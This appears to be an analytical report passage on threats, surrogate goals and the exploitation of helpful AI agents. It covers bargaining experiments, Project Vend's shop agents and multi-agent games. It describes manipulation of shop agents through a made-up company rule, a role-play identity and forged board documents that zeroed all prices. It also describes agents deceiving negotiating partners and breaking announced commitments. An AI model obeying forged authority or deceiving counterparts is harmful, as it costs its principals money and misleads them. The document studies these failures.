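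A threatener that loses by doing harm has no reason to do it once the agent has refused, so the chance p needs explaining. Tobias Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this as a game in which the target decides whether to give in and the threatener then decides whether to carry out the threat. If both know that carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, the target should refuse and the threatener will do nothing. But the threatener may know something the target doesn't, such as how much it would gain from a reputation for keeping its word. The target then has to estimate the chance that carrying out the threat is worthwhile for the threatener, and should give in if the demand is smaller than that chance times the harm. If the threatener in the example demands 30, the agent refuses because the expected harm is only 20, but one time in five the stranger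 loses 100.

### Refusing all threats

An agent can try to prevent threats by making it known that it never gives in. This works if threateners can foresee the refusal and lose something by making a threat that fails. Suppose a threatener demands 15 points, carries out one in five of the threats that the agent refuses, and loses 5 points each time it does so. It loses an average of 1 point per refused threat, so threatening is profitable if the agent gives in more than one time in 16. An agent that refuses nine times out of ten is therefore still worth threatening. If the threatener carried out every refused threat, threatening would be profitable only if the agent gave in more than one time in four.

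To stick to its policy, a considerate agent has to refuse a demand for 15 even though it values refusal at −20. A threatener may doubt that it will, so the agent has to bind itself in advance.

Even a firm policy of refusing to give in does not deter some threateners. A threatener may have committed itself before it learned of the policy, for example by programming a machine to carry out the harm automatically. It may also not know about the policy, or think the agent is bluffing. A spiteful threatener enjoys the harm, so it loses nothing when the agent refuses.

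Two parties can also make incompatible commitments at the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if their demands conflict, but this would encourage the other to demand more.

Baumann sees another risk in his 2017 proposal for dealing with threats. Refusing threats makes threateners worse off, so to deter others from refusing, they may punish agents that adopt this policy. He does not think this rules out refusal, but the punishment would fall on whatever the agent really cares about.

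When refusal fails to deter a threat, a considerate agent has to accept that someone else will suffer for its policy. Suppose that giving in would attract ten demands a year, each for 15 points, while refusing deters all but one threatener, who then harms a stranger. The agent saves 150 points and the stranger loses 100. The policy is better by the agent's own standard, but the stranger never agreed to it and gets none of the savings. The agent can warn or protect the stranger without giving in, but it can't promise that refusal will harm nobody.

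### Giving the threatener a harmless target

A surrogate goal is meant to make failed threats harmless. The agent comes to treat a harmless event as if it were as bad as the harm it wants to avoid, so that threateners can threaten that event instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in 2017.

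Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who fears that someone will threaten to kill her unless she hands over money. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. A threatener can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, she survives.

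In the stranger example, the agent could treat the threatener burning its own money as just as bad as harm to the stranger. It would still pay up to 20 points and refuse a demand for 30. If the agent refused, the threatener would still have a 0.2 chance of acting, but it would burn money and the stranger would lose nothing. The substitution therefore saves 20 points on average each time the agent refuses, and nothing when it pays.

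The substitute should be so rare that the agent doesn't waste effort preventing it when nobody is making a threat, or it should matter to the agent only as part of a threat. It must also be separate from the original goal, because if Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, one death threat would target both goals. Baumann suggests a harm that can vary in size, such as the sphere, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can make it larger instead of adding a death threat.

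### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalise surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements, which are changes guaranteed to leave nobody worse off even if nobody can predict how the parties would otherwise have bargained.

In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each sends a representative to decide whether to demand it. The representatives would normally bring armies, with these payoffs:

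| | Other demands | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war. The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but still pay them according to the same table, including the −3 if both make demands. The representatives face the same incentives, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The other outcomes are unchanged.

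The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option if an alternative is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. Each country's instructions must also depend on the other country giving the same ones, because a country without an army loses 5 points to a country with one.

Both sides can sometimes gain even when they don't clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let players make binding agreements to pay each other. In their version of Chicken, the players get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. One player can also concede, which gives the other 8 and the conceding player nothing. The players agree to make their moves on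 paper and then convert the result into real actions and payments that bring every payoff halfway to 5:

| Moves on paper | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player dares, for example, the second concedes and the first gives them 3 of the 8 points. If both dare, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of the real clash and a 7 in 12 chance of both swerving. The players don't have to agree on who would have won the original game, and disagreement about that often prevents a settlement.

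### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models would respond to a harmless substitute as they would to a real threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

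The models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers collected 20 responses to each version. They first had to write elaborate instructions to get usable behaviour. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few pointless threats in training, so they treated anything a threatener mentioned as something that must matter to the target.

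They compared four methods:

1. A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones. The researchers trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
3. A three-step procedure asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a decision. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
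4. A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

In the three-step procedure, the model that makes the decision receives only the rewritten threat. If it were told the real threat was to burn money, it might refuse more often because nobody would be hurt.

The researchers also used 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. A good surrogate goal should not change the model's behaviour in these scenarios.

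| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The prompt changed responses to ordinary threats more and sometimes lowered test scores. Claude 3 Opus's scores fell a lot, apparently because it refused to answer more questions. GPT-4's scores stayed about the same, but it became much more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it had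 the fewest side effects. It worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

These experiments show that developers can give a model this behaviour, at least when it has only two possible responses. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow a simple prompt more reliably. The tests included only threats against the user, not threats to harm strangers, and no threatener could choose between the real target and the substitute. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

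### Would threateners accept the substitute?

If the agent responds the same way to both threats and they are equally hard for the threatener to carry out, the threatener has no reason to prefer the substitute. The agent can make the substitute slightly more attractive, for example by giving in to it a little more often. But the agent doesn't know exactly how hard each threat would be for the threatener to carry out, so a small advantage may not be enough.

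Baumann's 2019 model illustrates this trade-off. If both targets cost the same to attack on average, half of the threats move to the substitute. If the substitute is cheaper by two standard deviations of the threatener's cost, about 92% of them move, but the target's expected bargaining loss is 3.6 times as high. Baumann concludes that a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile in some cases, though it still could be if the original harm is very large.

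The threatener must also believe that the agent cares about the substitute. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that people usually judge what others value by watching what they do. An agent that tries to prevent money from being burned only when someone threatens to burn it gives little sign that it cares. The agent could show that it cares by spending resources on prevention at other times, but that would be wasteful. Developers could instead let others inspect the agent's goals or its three-step procedure. But an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns of the goal can use it to make threats.

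Surrogate goals are also harder to use when several considerate agents care about the same person. Suppose five agents would each pay up to 20 points to protect the stranger. One threat against the stranger could bring in 100 points, while a threat against one agent's surrogate goal brings in at most 20. The threatener will therefore keep threatening the stranger unless all five agents adopt the same surrogate goal. Baumann illustrates this problem with Alice, whose relatives also want her to live. He adds that each agent might prefer a less common surrogate goal, to avoid paying in response to threats meant for others.

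The threatener may also worry that the agent will bargain harder once failed threats are harmless. If the agent's principal knows that refusal can no longer hurt the stranger, they may tell the agent to pay nothing. The threatener would then do better by threatening the stranger again. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers requiring each side to make the same demands it would have made if the other had not accepted the substitution. It regards the exact conditions under which agents would agree as an open question.

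Even if threateners accept the substitute, the agent still loses whatever it gives them. Its losses could grow, because people who would never threaten a stranger's life might be willing to threaten to burn their own money. Threatening to kill someone is a crime almost everywhere, while threatening to burn one's own money usually is not.

A safe Pareto improvement is also an improvement only over how the parties would otherwise have bargained. If an agent normally gives in to some threateners and refuses others, a surrogate goal makes the refusals less harmful. But refusing everyone might be better still, because it might deter most threats. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for the approach.

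Baumann suggests that an agent first adopt a surrogate goal and then refuse threats, so that any punishment for refusing falls on the substitute. But if the agent refuses every threat, targeting the substitute no longer gives threateners a better chance of getting what they demand. They would choose it only if it were easier to attack, and even then a spiteful threatener would prefer to hurt the stranger.

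## People who take advantage of helpful language models

The language models in the surrogate-goal experiments read scripted threats and could only give in or refuse. An agent that runs a shop deals with customers who haggle, plead, make things up and come back the next day. These customers can get a lot from the agent without making threats. The best-documented case is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude models run a small shop.

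### The office shop

In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

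Customers talked Claudius, a language model running a shop, into issuing numerous discount codes. Claudius then let many other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

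Claudius turned down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was much less firm when customers only wanted a lower price.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as its manager, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

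The shop's results improved, and weeks with a loss became rare. After the manager, Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many.

The fall in discounts may overstate the change. A discount gives up part of the price, while a refund or credit gives up all of it. Suppose a shop goes from 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 to 20 such discounts and 30 such refunds. It now grants 80% fewer discounts, but it gives up $340 in revenue instead of $300. Anthropic reported how the numbers of refunds and credits changed, but not how much money they involved. Some customers may also have deserved their refunds, and a busier shop would have more such customers.

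Anthropic thinks the business may have improved despite the manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. It gives more credit to the required checks and better prompts, and says employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. Several of these changes overlapped, so it's impossible to tell from the figures how much each one helped.

### The newsroom test

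Anthropic then handed the shop over to reporters at The Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern's article on the three-week test, republished by To Vima, covers both versions of the agent. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025) adds that Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own.

The first version of Claudius, the language model running the shop, kept to its rules while only a handful of people could message it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them sent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius to adopt a fictional identity, and it announced a giveaway that was meant to last a day. Another cited a company rule that didn't exist, and Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

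The second version had the newer model and the manager, and at first it rejected requests for lower prices. The reporter who had sent the 140 messages then produced forged company documents in which a board suspended the manager's powers and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again.

A shop with many customers is hard to protect if one of them can get the price cut to zero for everyone. If each of 70 people had a 5% chance of talking the agent into this, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 97%. However, these customers had been invited to break the system, and Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the test, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than those the company offers the public. The test is therefore good evidence of what determined people can achieve, but not of how much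 a shop would lose to ordinary customers.

### Concern for the customer or a wish to please

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. In its view, the models made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Nobody has run the shop using a model that lacked this training, so the explanation is untested. It also combines two dispositions, since a friend may be generous because they care how you are doing or because they want you to be pleased with them. The agent may also have given things away because it believed false claims or lost track of its own decisions.

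An agent that gives weight to its customers' interests should welcome trades that benefit them. One customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. The sale would have benefited both the customer and the shop, but Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Some gifts are also weak evidence that an agent cares about its customers. If a cube costs the shop $60 and the customer values it at $40, the shop loses more from giving it away than the customer gains, so an agent that weighed both equally would refuse.

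Simulated complaints provide better evidence of concern for customers. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) created 2,500 scenarios from real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, retailers, and ride-hailing and delivery companies. Language models played both the customer and the service agent, and the agent could offer compensation at its discretion. Most models offered more for more serious failures. On a normalised scale, GPT-5's average offer rose from 0.21 for minor complaints to 0.30 for serious ones. This pattern could come from concern for the customer or from imitating how companies usually compensate people.

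The timing of the offers points more towards a wish to please. The customer revealed the facts gradually, and the agents often offered money before they had heard most of them:

| Model | First offer in turn 1 | First offer in turn 2 | Facts disclosed by the first offer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 5% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 17% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 48% | 26% |

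An agent concerned about how badly things had gone for the customer would have reason to ask more questions before making an offer. Ng and colleagues think the agents used early offers as an easy way to close the complaint. They also found that very aggressive customers could push agents into accommodating them too much.

Ng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on good examples of complaint handling and then on pairs of better and worse replies. The average compensation it gave customers fell by 48%, while the share of customers who accepted the outcome rose from 79% to 96%. This suggests that developers can train a model to give away less money without serving customers worse, at least when the customers are simulated.

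Claudius's response to the employee who questioned the staff discount also seems to come from a wish to please. It agreed with the employee, who wanted fewer discounts, and promised to abolish them, but then agreed with customers who wanted more. Concern for customers could explain the discounts, but not the promise.

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl et al., 2026) tested the effect of telling an agent to be helpful. Four models each handled 400 simulated requests to return goods, all in cases where Amazon's policy was ambiguous. Agents told to be very helpful refused least often, and those told to be direct refused most often. The association between instructions and refusals was statistically clear but weak (Cramér's V was 0.19, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). This gives some support to Anthropic's suspicion, but the study varied the agents' instructions rather than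 their training, and the very helpful agents sometimes passed a case to a human instead of granting a refund.

Emotional customers gained little in the same simulations. The correlation between a customer's neuroticism, or tendency towards negative emotion, and an outcome that favoured the customer over the company was only 0.11. Anger even seemed to backfire in *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), in which models acting as buyers and sellers bargained over 350 consumer products, each prompted to have one of six emotions. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations and happy ones in 28.91%, though the happy buyers got worse prices than fearful ones. However, the buyer's emotion mainly affected whether offers were accepted or rejected, so an angry buyer that walked away would lower the deal rate even if the seller was ready to make concessions. A customer with a complaint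 is also in a stronger position than a buyer, because the company is expected to make amends.

Conversation can make a model more generous. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compared model negotiators with human ones, reports that GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured buyers and conceded more when the two sides could talk. In the bargaining game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while people made strategic concessions out of a sense of fairness. Total gains could look similar despite these differences, so a shop can't tell from its accounts alone why its agent was generous.

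### False claims and forgotten decisions

Claudius showed its credulity in the office shop most clearly when staff voted on a name for the manager. One employee claimed, without evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for a certain name. Claudius accepted this and ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected the actual head of the business, so the project's overseers had to step in. No customer in need was involved, so concern for one cannot explain the mistake, though agreeing may have pleased the employee who made the claim.

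The agents in the newsroom refused lower prices until they saw the forged documents, which also suggests credulity. Anthropic and Andon Labs offered another explanation, that the model could more easily lose sight of its goals as messages and instructions piled up. The forged documents arrived after much of this history had accumulated, so the newsroom test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Showing the same documents to an agent with no history would help.

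None of these controlled studies measures how much a person can gain by lying to a shop agent. The customers in Ng and colleagues' simulations described complaints that were real within the scenario. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) measures credulity separately from bargaining success, but in negotiations between AI agents. The early offers are still worrying, because an agent that offers compensation after hearing a fifth of the facts has little chance of noticing that the rest of the story is inconsistent.

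Poor record-keeping explains some mistakes that involved no pleading. In the first phase, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and it quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. An inventory system that displays costs can prevent the pricing mistake. But poor record-keeping does not explain why Seymour Cash approved about eight in nine of the requests for leniency that Claudius brought to it.

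An AI agent can also seem kind or patient when it has only forgotten a rule. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a later shop in San Francisco, where Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and two human employees to manage. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written itself, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

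Faulty memory probably also makes agents too strict at times, as well as too lenient. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful effects of stored memories, lists both risks. An agent that remembers refunding lost parcels may refund a customer who signed for their parcel, while one that remembers a forum's warnings about dishonest customers may refuse refunds to everyone who returns a lot of goods. Claudius's pricing mistakes mostly favoured customers, which suggests that something besides bad memory contributed to them.

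The right remedy depends on why Claudius gave things away. If it believed forged documents, lowering its caring coefficient for customers would make it less kind to honest ones and would not stop it from believing the next forgery. If it gave in to whoever was talking to it, better records would help it keep track of the shop's interests but would not make it firmer. There is stronger evidence that Claudius was credulous and wanted to please than that it acted out of concern for customers. Exploitation in the strict sense requires that someone gain from an agent's concern for others, so Project Vend is an uncertain example of it.

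### Who bears the loss

Whatever the cause, Claudius was spending its principals' money. The considerate agent in the workshop lowers its own score when it helps, which limits how much it will give. A shop agent has no money of its own to lose, so its generosity isn't limited in this way unless it also gives enough weight to its owner's losses.

Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* reports that a UK shop owner described on Reddit how a customer talked his chatbot into a 25% discount and then negotiated it up to 80%. The customer placed an order of more than £8,000. The owner said he would lose thousands on materials alone, and that the customer threatened to take him to small claims court if he cancelled. His account is unverified, but it shows how an agent's concession can turn into a legal dispute for its principal.

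Customers might hold back if they knew that a person would bear the loss. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested a related question in a laboratory. Participants divided 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent, over up to three rounds of offers. Delay reduced what both sides got, so an equal split was worth 50 points to each side at first, 30 to one and 20 to the other after one rejection, and 18 and 8 after two. Participants earned 40 yen per point in one randomly chosen game out of ten. In one version, the AI agent's earnings could go to another participant.

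Participants offered more to other people than to the AI agent. When a person could benefit from the agent's earnings, participants became more willing to accept unfair offers from it and reached agreement sooner, but they did not offer it significantly more. A customer who proposes a discount is in much the same position as a participant making an offer, so telling customers that the shop has a human owner may do little to reduce the discounts they ask for.

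Other customers may also bear part of the loss. If a shop raises its prices to cover concessions to customers who insist, customers who never ask for a discount pay for them too. In Borkakoty and colleagues' simulations, more agreeable customers got worse outcomes relative to the company's interests, though the effect was tiny (a correlation of −0.05).

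## Language-model agents exploited by other agents

Claudius dealt with human customers, but companies are also building agents that bargain and share work with other software agents. As with Claudius, an agent that does worse than its counterpart may have conceded out of concern for the other side, or it may have reasoned badly, believed a lie or misunderstood what its principal wanted.

Few experiments separate these causes directly. The best clues are what the losing agent knew, what it told the other side, and whether the result changed when researchers replaced the model or rewrote its instructions.

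### One defector in a fishery

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource such as the fish in a lake. In each round, the agents discuss how much to take, and then each chooses its own catch. If they keep taking fish faster than the population can replace them, the fish run out.

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, made one of four agents uncooperative. It followed one of six strategies: taking more than its share behind polite language, making promises it planned to break, threatening the others, punishing them even at a loss to itself, moving first to dictate terms, or grabbing fish early for fear that others would. Before each game, the researchers' software drafted several plans for this agent and chose one based partly on how profitable, persuasive and hard to detect it would be.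 The software revised the plan after every round.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that cooperative groups lasted all 12 rounds with no overuse, while uncooperative strategies caused collapse within one to seven rounds. The averages for each model are less tidy. Overuse here is the share of catches that exceeded the sustainable limit:

| Model | Rounds survived, no defector | Rounds survived, one defector | Overuse, no defector | Overuse, one defector |
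|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama, 405 billion parameters | 10 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 8 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

When no defector was present, only the two GPT models had a perfect record. Groups of Mistral-7B emptied the lake after about one round whether or not anyone was trying to exploit them, so they failed because they lacked ability.

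The defector does not seem to have profited much either. In the GPT-4.1-mini groups, the average catch fell from 120 per agent to 47.7, and the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality on which 0 means equal shares) was 0.3. If the three cooperators caught equal amounts, these figures imply about 105 for the defector and 29 for each of the others. This estimate is rough because it uses averages across all six strategies. It suggests that the defector caught much more than its partners but less than the 120 it would have caught by cooperating, so a purely selfish agent that foresaw this would have kept to the limit.

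For the same reason, the cooperators' restraint is poor evidence that they cared about each other. An agent that wants as many fish as possible over 12 rounds also does well to hold back while the others do. The cooperators also had little chance to be too forgiving, because open greed and moving first emptied the lake almost at once, before they could respond. Groups lasted longer with an agent that made false promises, and the cooperators' credulity may have mattered more there. The experiment shows how much damage one determined defector can do, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary agents would defect, because the researchers had instructed this one to.

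### Promises over a shared bill

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents from different AI companies, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each match, five agents played ten rounds of one of six games. Each round, every agent made a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The study covered 126 combinations of game and group, with 20 matches of each.

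The clearest losses came in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish gives a diner $10 of enjoyment and adds $8 to the bill, while the cheap one gives $5 and adds $2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $5 of enjoyment and pays only $1.20 of the extra $6, ending up $3.80 better off, while the other four lose $1.20 each. Each diner finishes with $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only $2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

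A considerate diner would order the cheap dish, whatever the others did, if its caring coefficient for them was above 3.80/4.80, or about 0.79. The Llama agents behaved somewhat like this among themselves, while groups made up entirely of GPT or Claude agents earned $2 each. These are the average payoffs per round for groups that included Llama, with a lone agent announcing first:

| Group | Llama | The other model |
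|---|---|---|
| Five Llama | 2.99 | – |
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Two Llama, three GPT | 4.38 | 1.53 |
| Two Llama, three Claude | 0.64 | 3.34 |
| Four Llama, one GPT | 2.60 | 4.15 |
| Four Llama, one Claude | 1.95 | 5.99 |

The payoffs indicate how often a lone Llama ordered the cheap dish. If the other four always order the expensive dish, Llama gets −$1.80 when it orders the cheap one and $2 when it orders the expensive one. Its average of $0.82 with GPT therefore means that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds, and its average of $0.02 with Claude means about 52%. The other agents' payoffs fit the same percentages. Llama thus subsidized the other agents' dinners in about half of its rounds with Claude, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds.

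Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models interpreting the announcements differently. They suggest that Llama treats an announcement of the cheap dish as a commitment and orders accordingly, while GPT and Claude treat it as non-binding. If so, Llama lost because it trusted promises that the others didn't keep. Llama also did worse when it announced last, after hearing more promises, which is consistent with this explanation.

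The explanation based on announcements fits other results less well. In the all-Llama groups, the agents broke 98% of their announcements, usually by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, so an agent in these groups had little reason to take announcements literally. When two Llamas joined three GPT agents, the Llamas had much higher payoffs than the GPT agents. These payoffs imply that the GPT agents ordered the cheap dish about nine times in ten, although GPT agents never gained from cooperation when they played only with each other. The explanation does not predict this change.

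Concern for others is another possible reason why Llama ordered the cheap dish, but the evidence is indirect. The prompts told every agent to maximise its own outcome, so an agent following them should eventually stop subsidising four companions who never reciprocate. However, Llama may simply have failed to work out that the expensive dish always gave it a higher payoff. Ordering the cheap dish gave Llama agents the best result when they played among themselves but left a lone Llama open to exploitation, much as unconditional cooperators do well together and badly with a selfish partner.

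An agent can earn more than others without making them worse off. In the El Farol game, agents choose whether to go to a bar. Those who stay at home get 0, and those who go get 10 each if fewer than half the group turns up and −5 each otherwise. When one Claude agent announced last in a group with four Llamas, it averaged 8.55 and they averaged 0.04. This gap is larger than any in the restaurant game, but the Llamas had averaged only 0.01 without Claude. They nearly always stayed at home, so Claude could usually get 10 by going. In the restaurant game, by contrast, replacing one of five Llamas with Claude reduced each remaining Llama's payoff from 2.99 to 1.95.

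The agents' trust in each other was also a poor guide to how considerate they were. After each round, they rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5. When Claude and GPT dined together, both at first said they would order the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing that they would order the expensive dish and doing so. They had learned to rely on each other's word, and their trust rose from about 1.3 to about 4, although they were as selfish as before and everyone's payoff stayed at $2.

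### Bargaining over groceries

In bargaining, a considerate agent might reveal the most it would pay, or accept a worse price because the other side needs the money. *Used Car Salesbots?* tested honesty and trust in negotiations between language models over rice, soap, tinned tuna and other cheap household items. Each seller had a minimum price and each buyer a higher maximum, so both could always gain from a deal. They exchanged messages and made simultaneous offers for up to six rounds. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, the item sold at the midpoint between the two offers.

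Five models each played 320 of these games against copies of themselves. In some games, only one side knew the other's limit. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $1 and the buyer would pay up to $2, leaving $1 to divide. In theory, a seller that knows both limits can hold out for nearly $2, and a buyer that knows only its own can't tell whether the seller is bluffing.

The informed agents did try to mislead their partners. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. GPT-5.2 rated the agents' honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful even against their own interest, and informed agents in the one-sided games averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. It rated the uninformed agents slightly credulous, at between 2.2 and 2.7 on a scale where 2 meant weighing claims critically. But the uninformed agents got the larger share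 of the gains with every model:

| Model | Share for an uninformed buyer | Share for an uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The researchers think the informed agents moved towards ambitious offers from partners that did not know how little room there was to bargain. This was a failure of bargaining skill. Both sides ran on the same model, so neither was more capable in general, and the better-informed side lost. An agent that bends the truth to get a better price probably isn't conceding out of kindness. Knowing the other side's limit may still have made some agents aim for a fair split, since copies that both had full information divided the gains almost equally. The low honesty ratings are evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out.

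The uninformed agents believed more than they should have but still came out ahead. A shop owner who tested an agent only for gullibility could therefore misjudge how much it would lose.

Training for profit removed some of this protection. In one setup, a small Qwen model trained as a seller charged an average price above the untrained buyer's maximum, so the buyer lost money on deals it could have refused. The trained seller's messages stayed bland, and the pressure came from its offers. When the same model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals, and in some conditions the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of the total available.

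### Markets where agents represent people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each then had a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total.

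Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Each person's interview, belongings and instructions were the same in all four versions, so this comparison isolates the effect of the model better than the experiments with invented goods do.

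People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For items that sold in at least two versions of the experiment, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, when the median price was only $12. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

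Some participants had asked for considerate agents, including one who wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Another participant told his agent to start with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price paid. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set higher asking prices, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for that.

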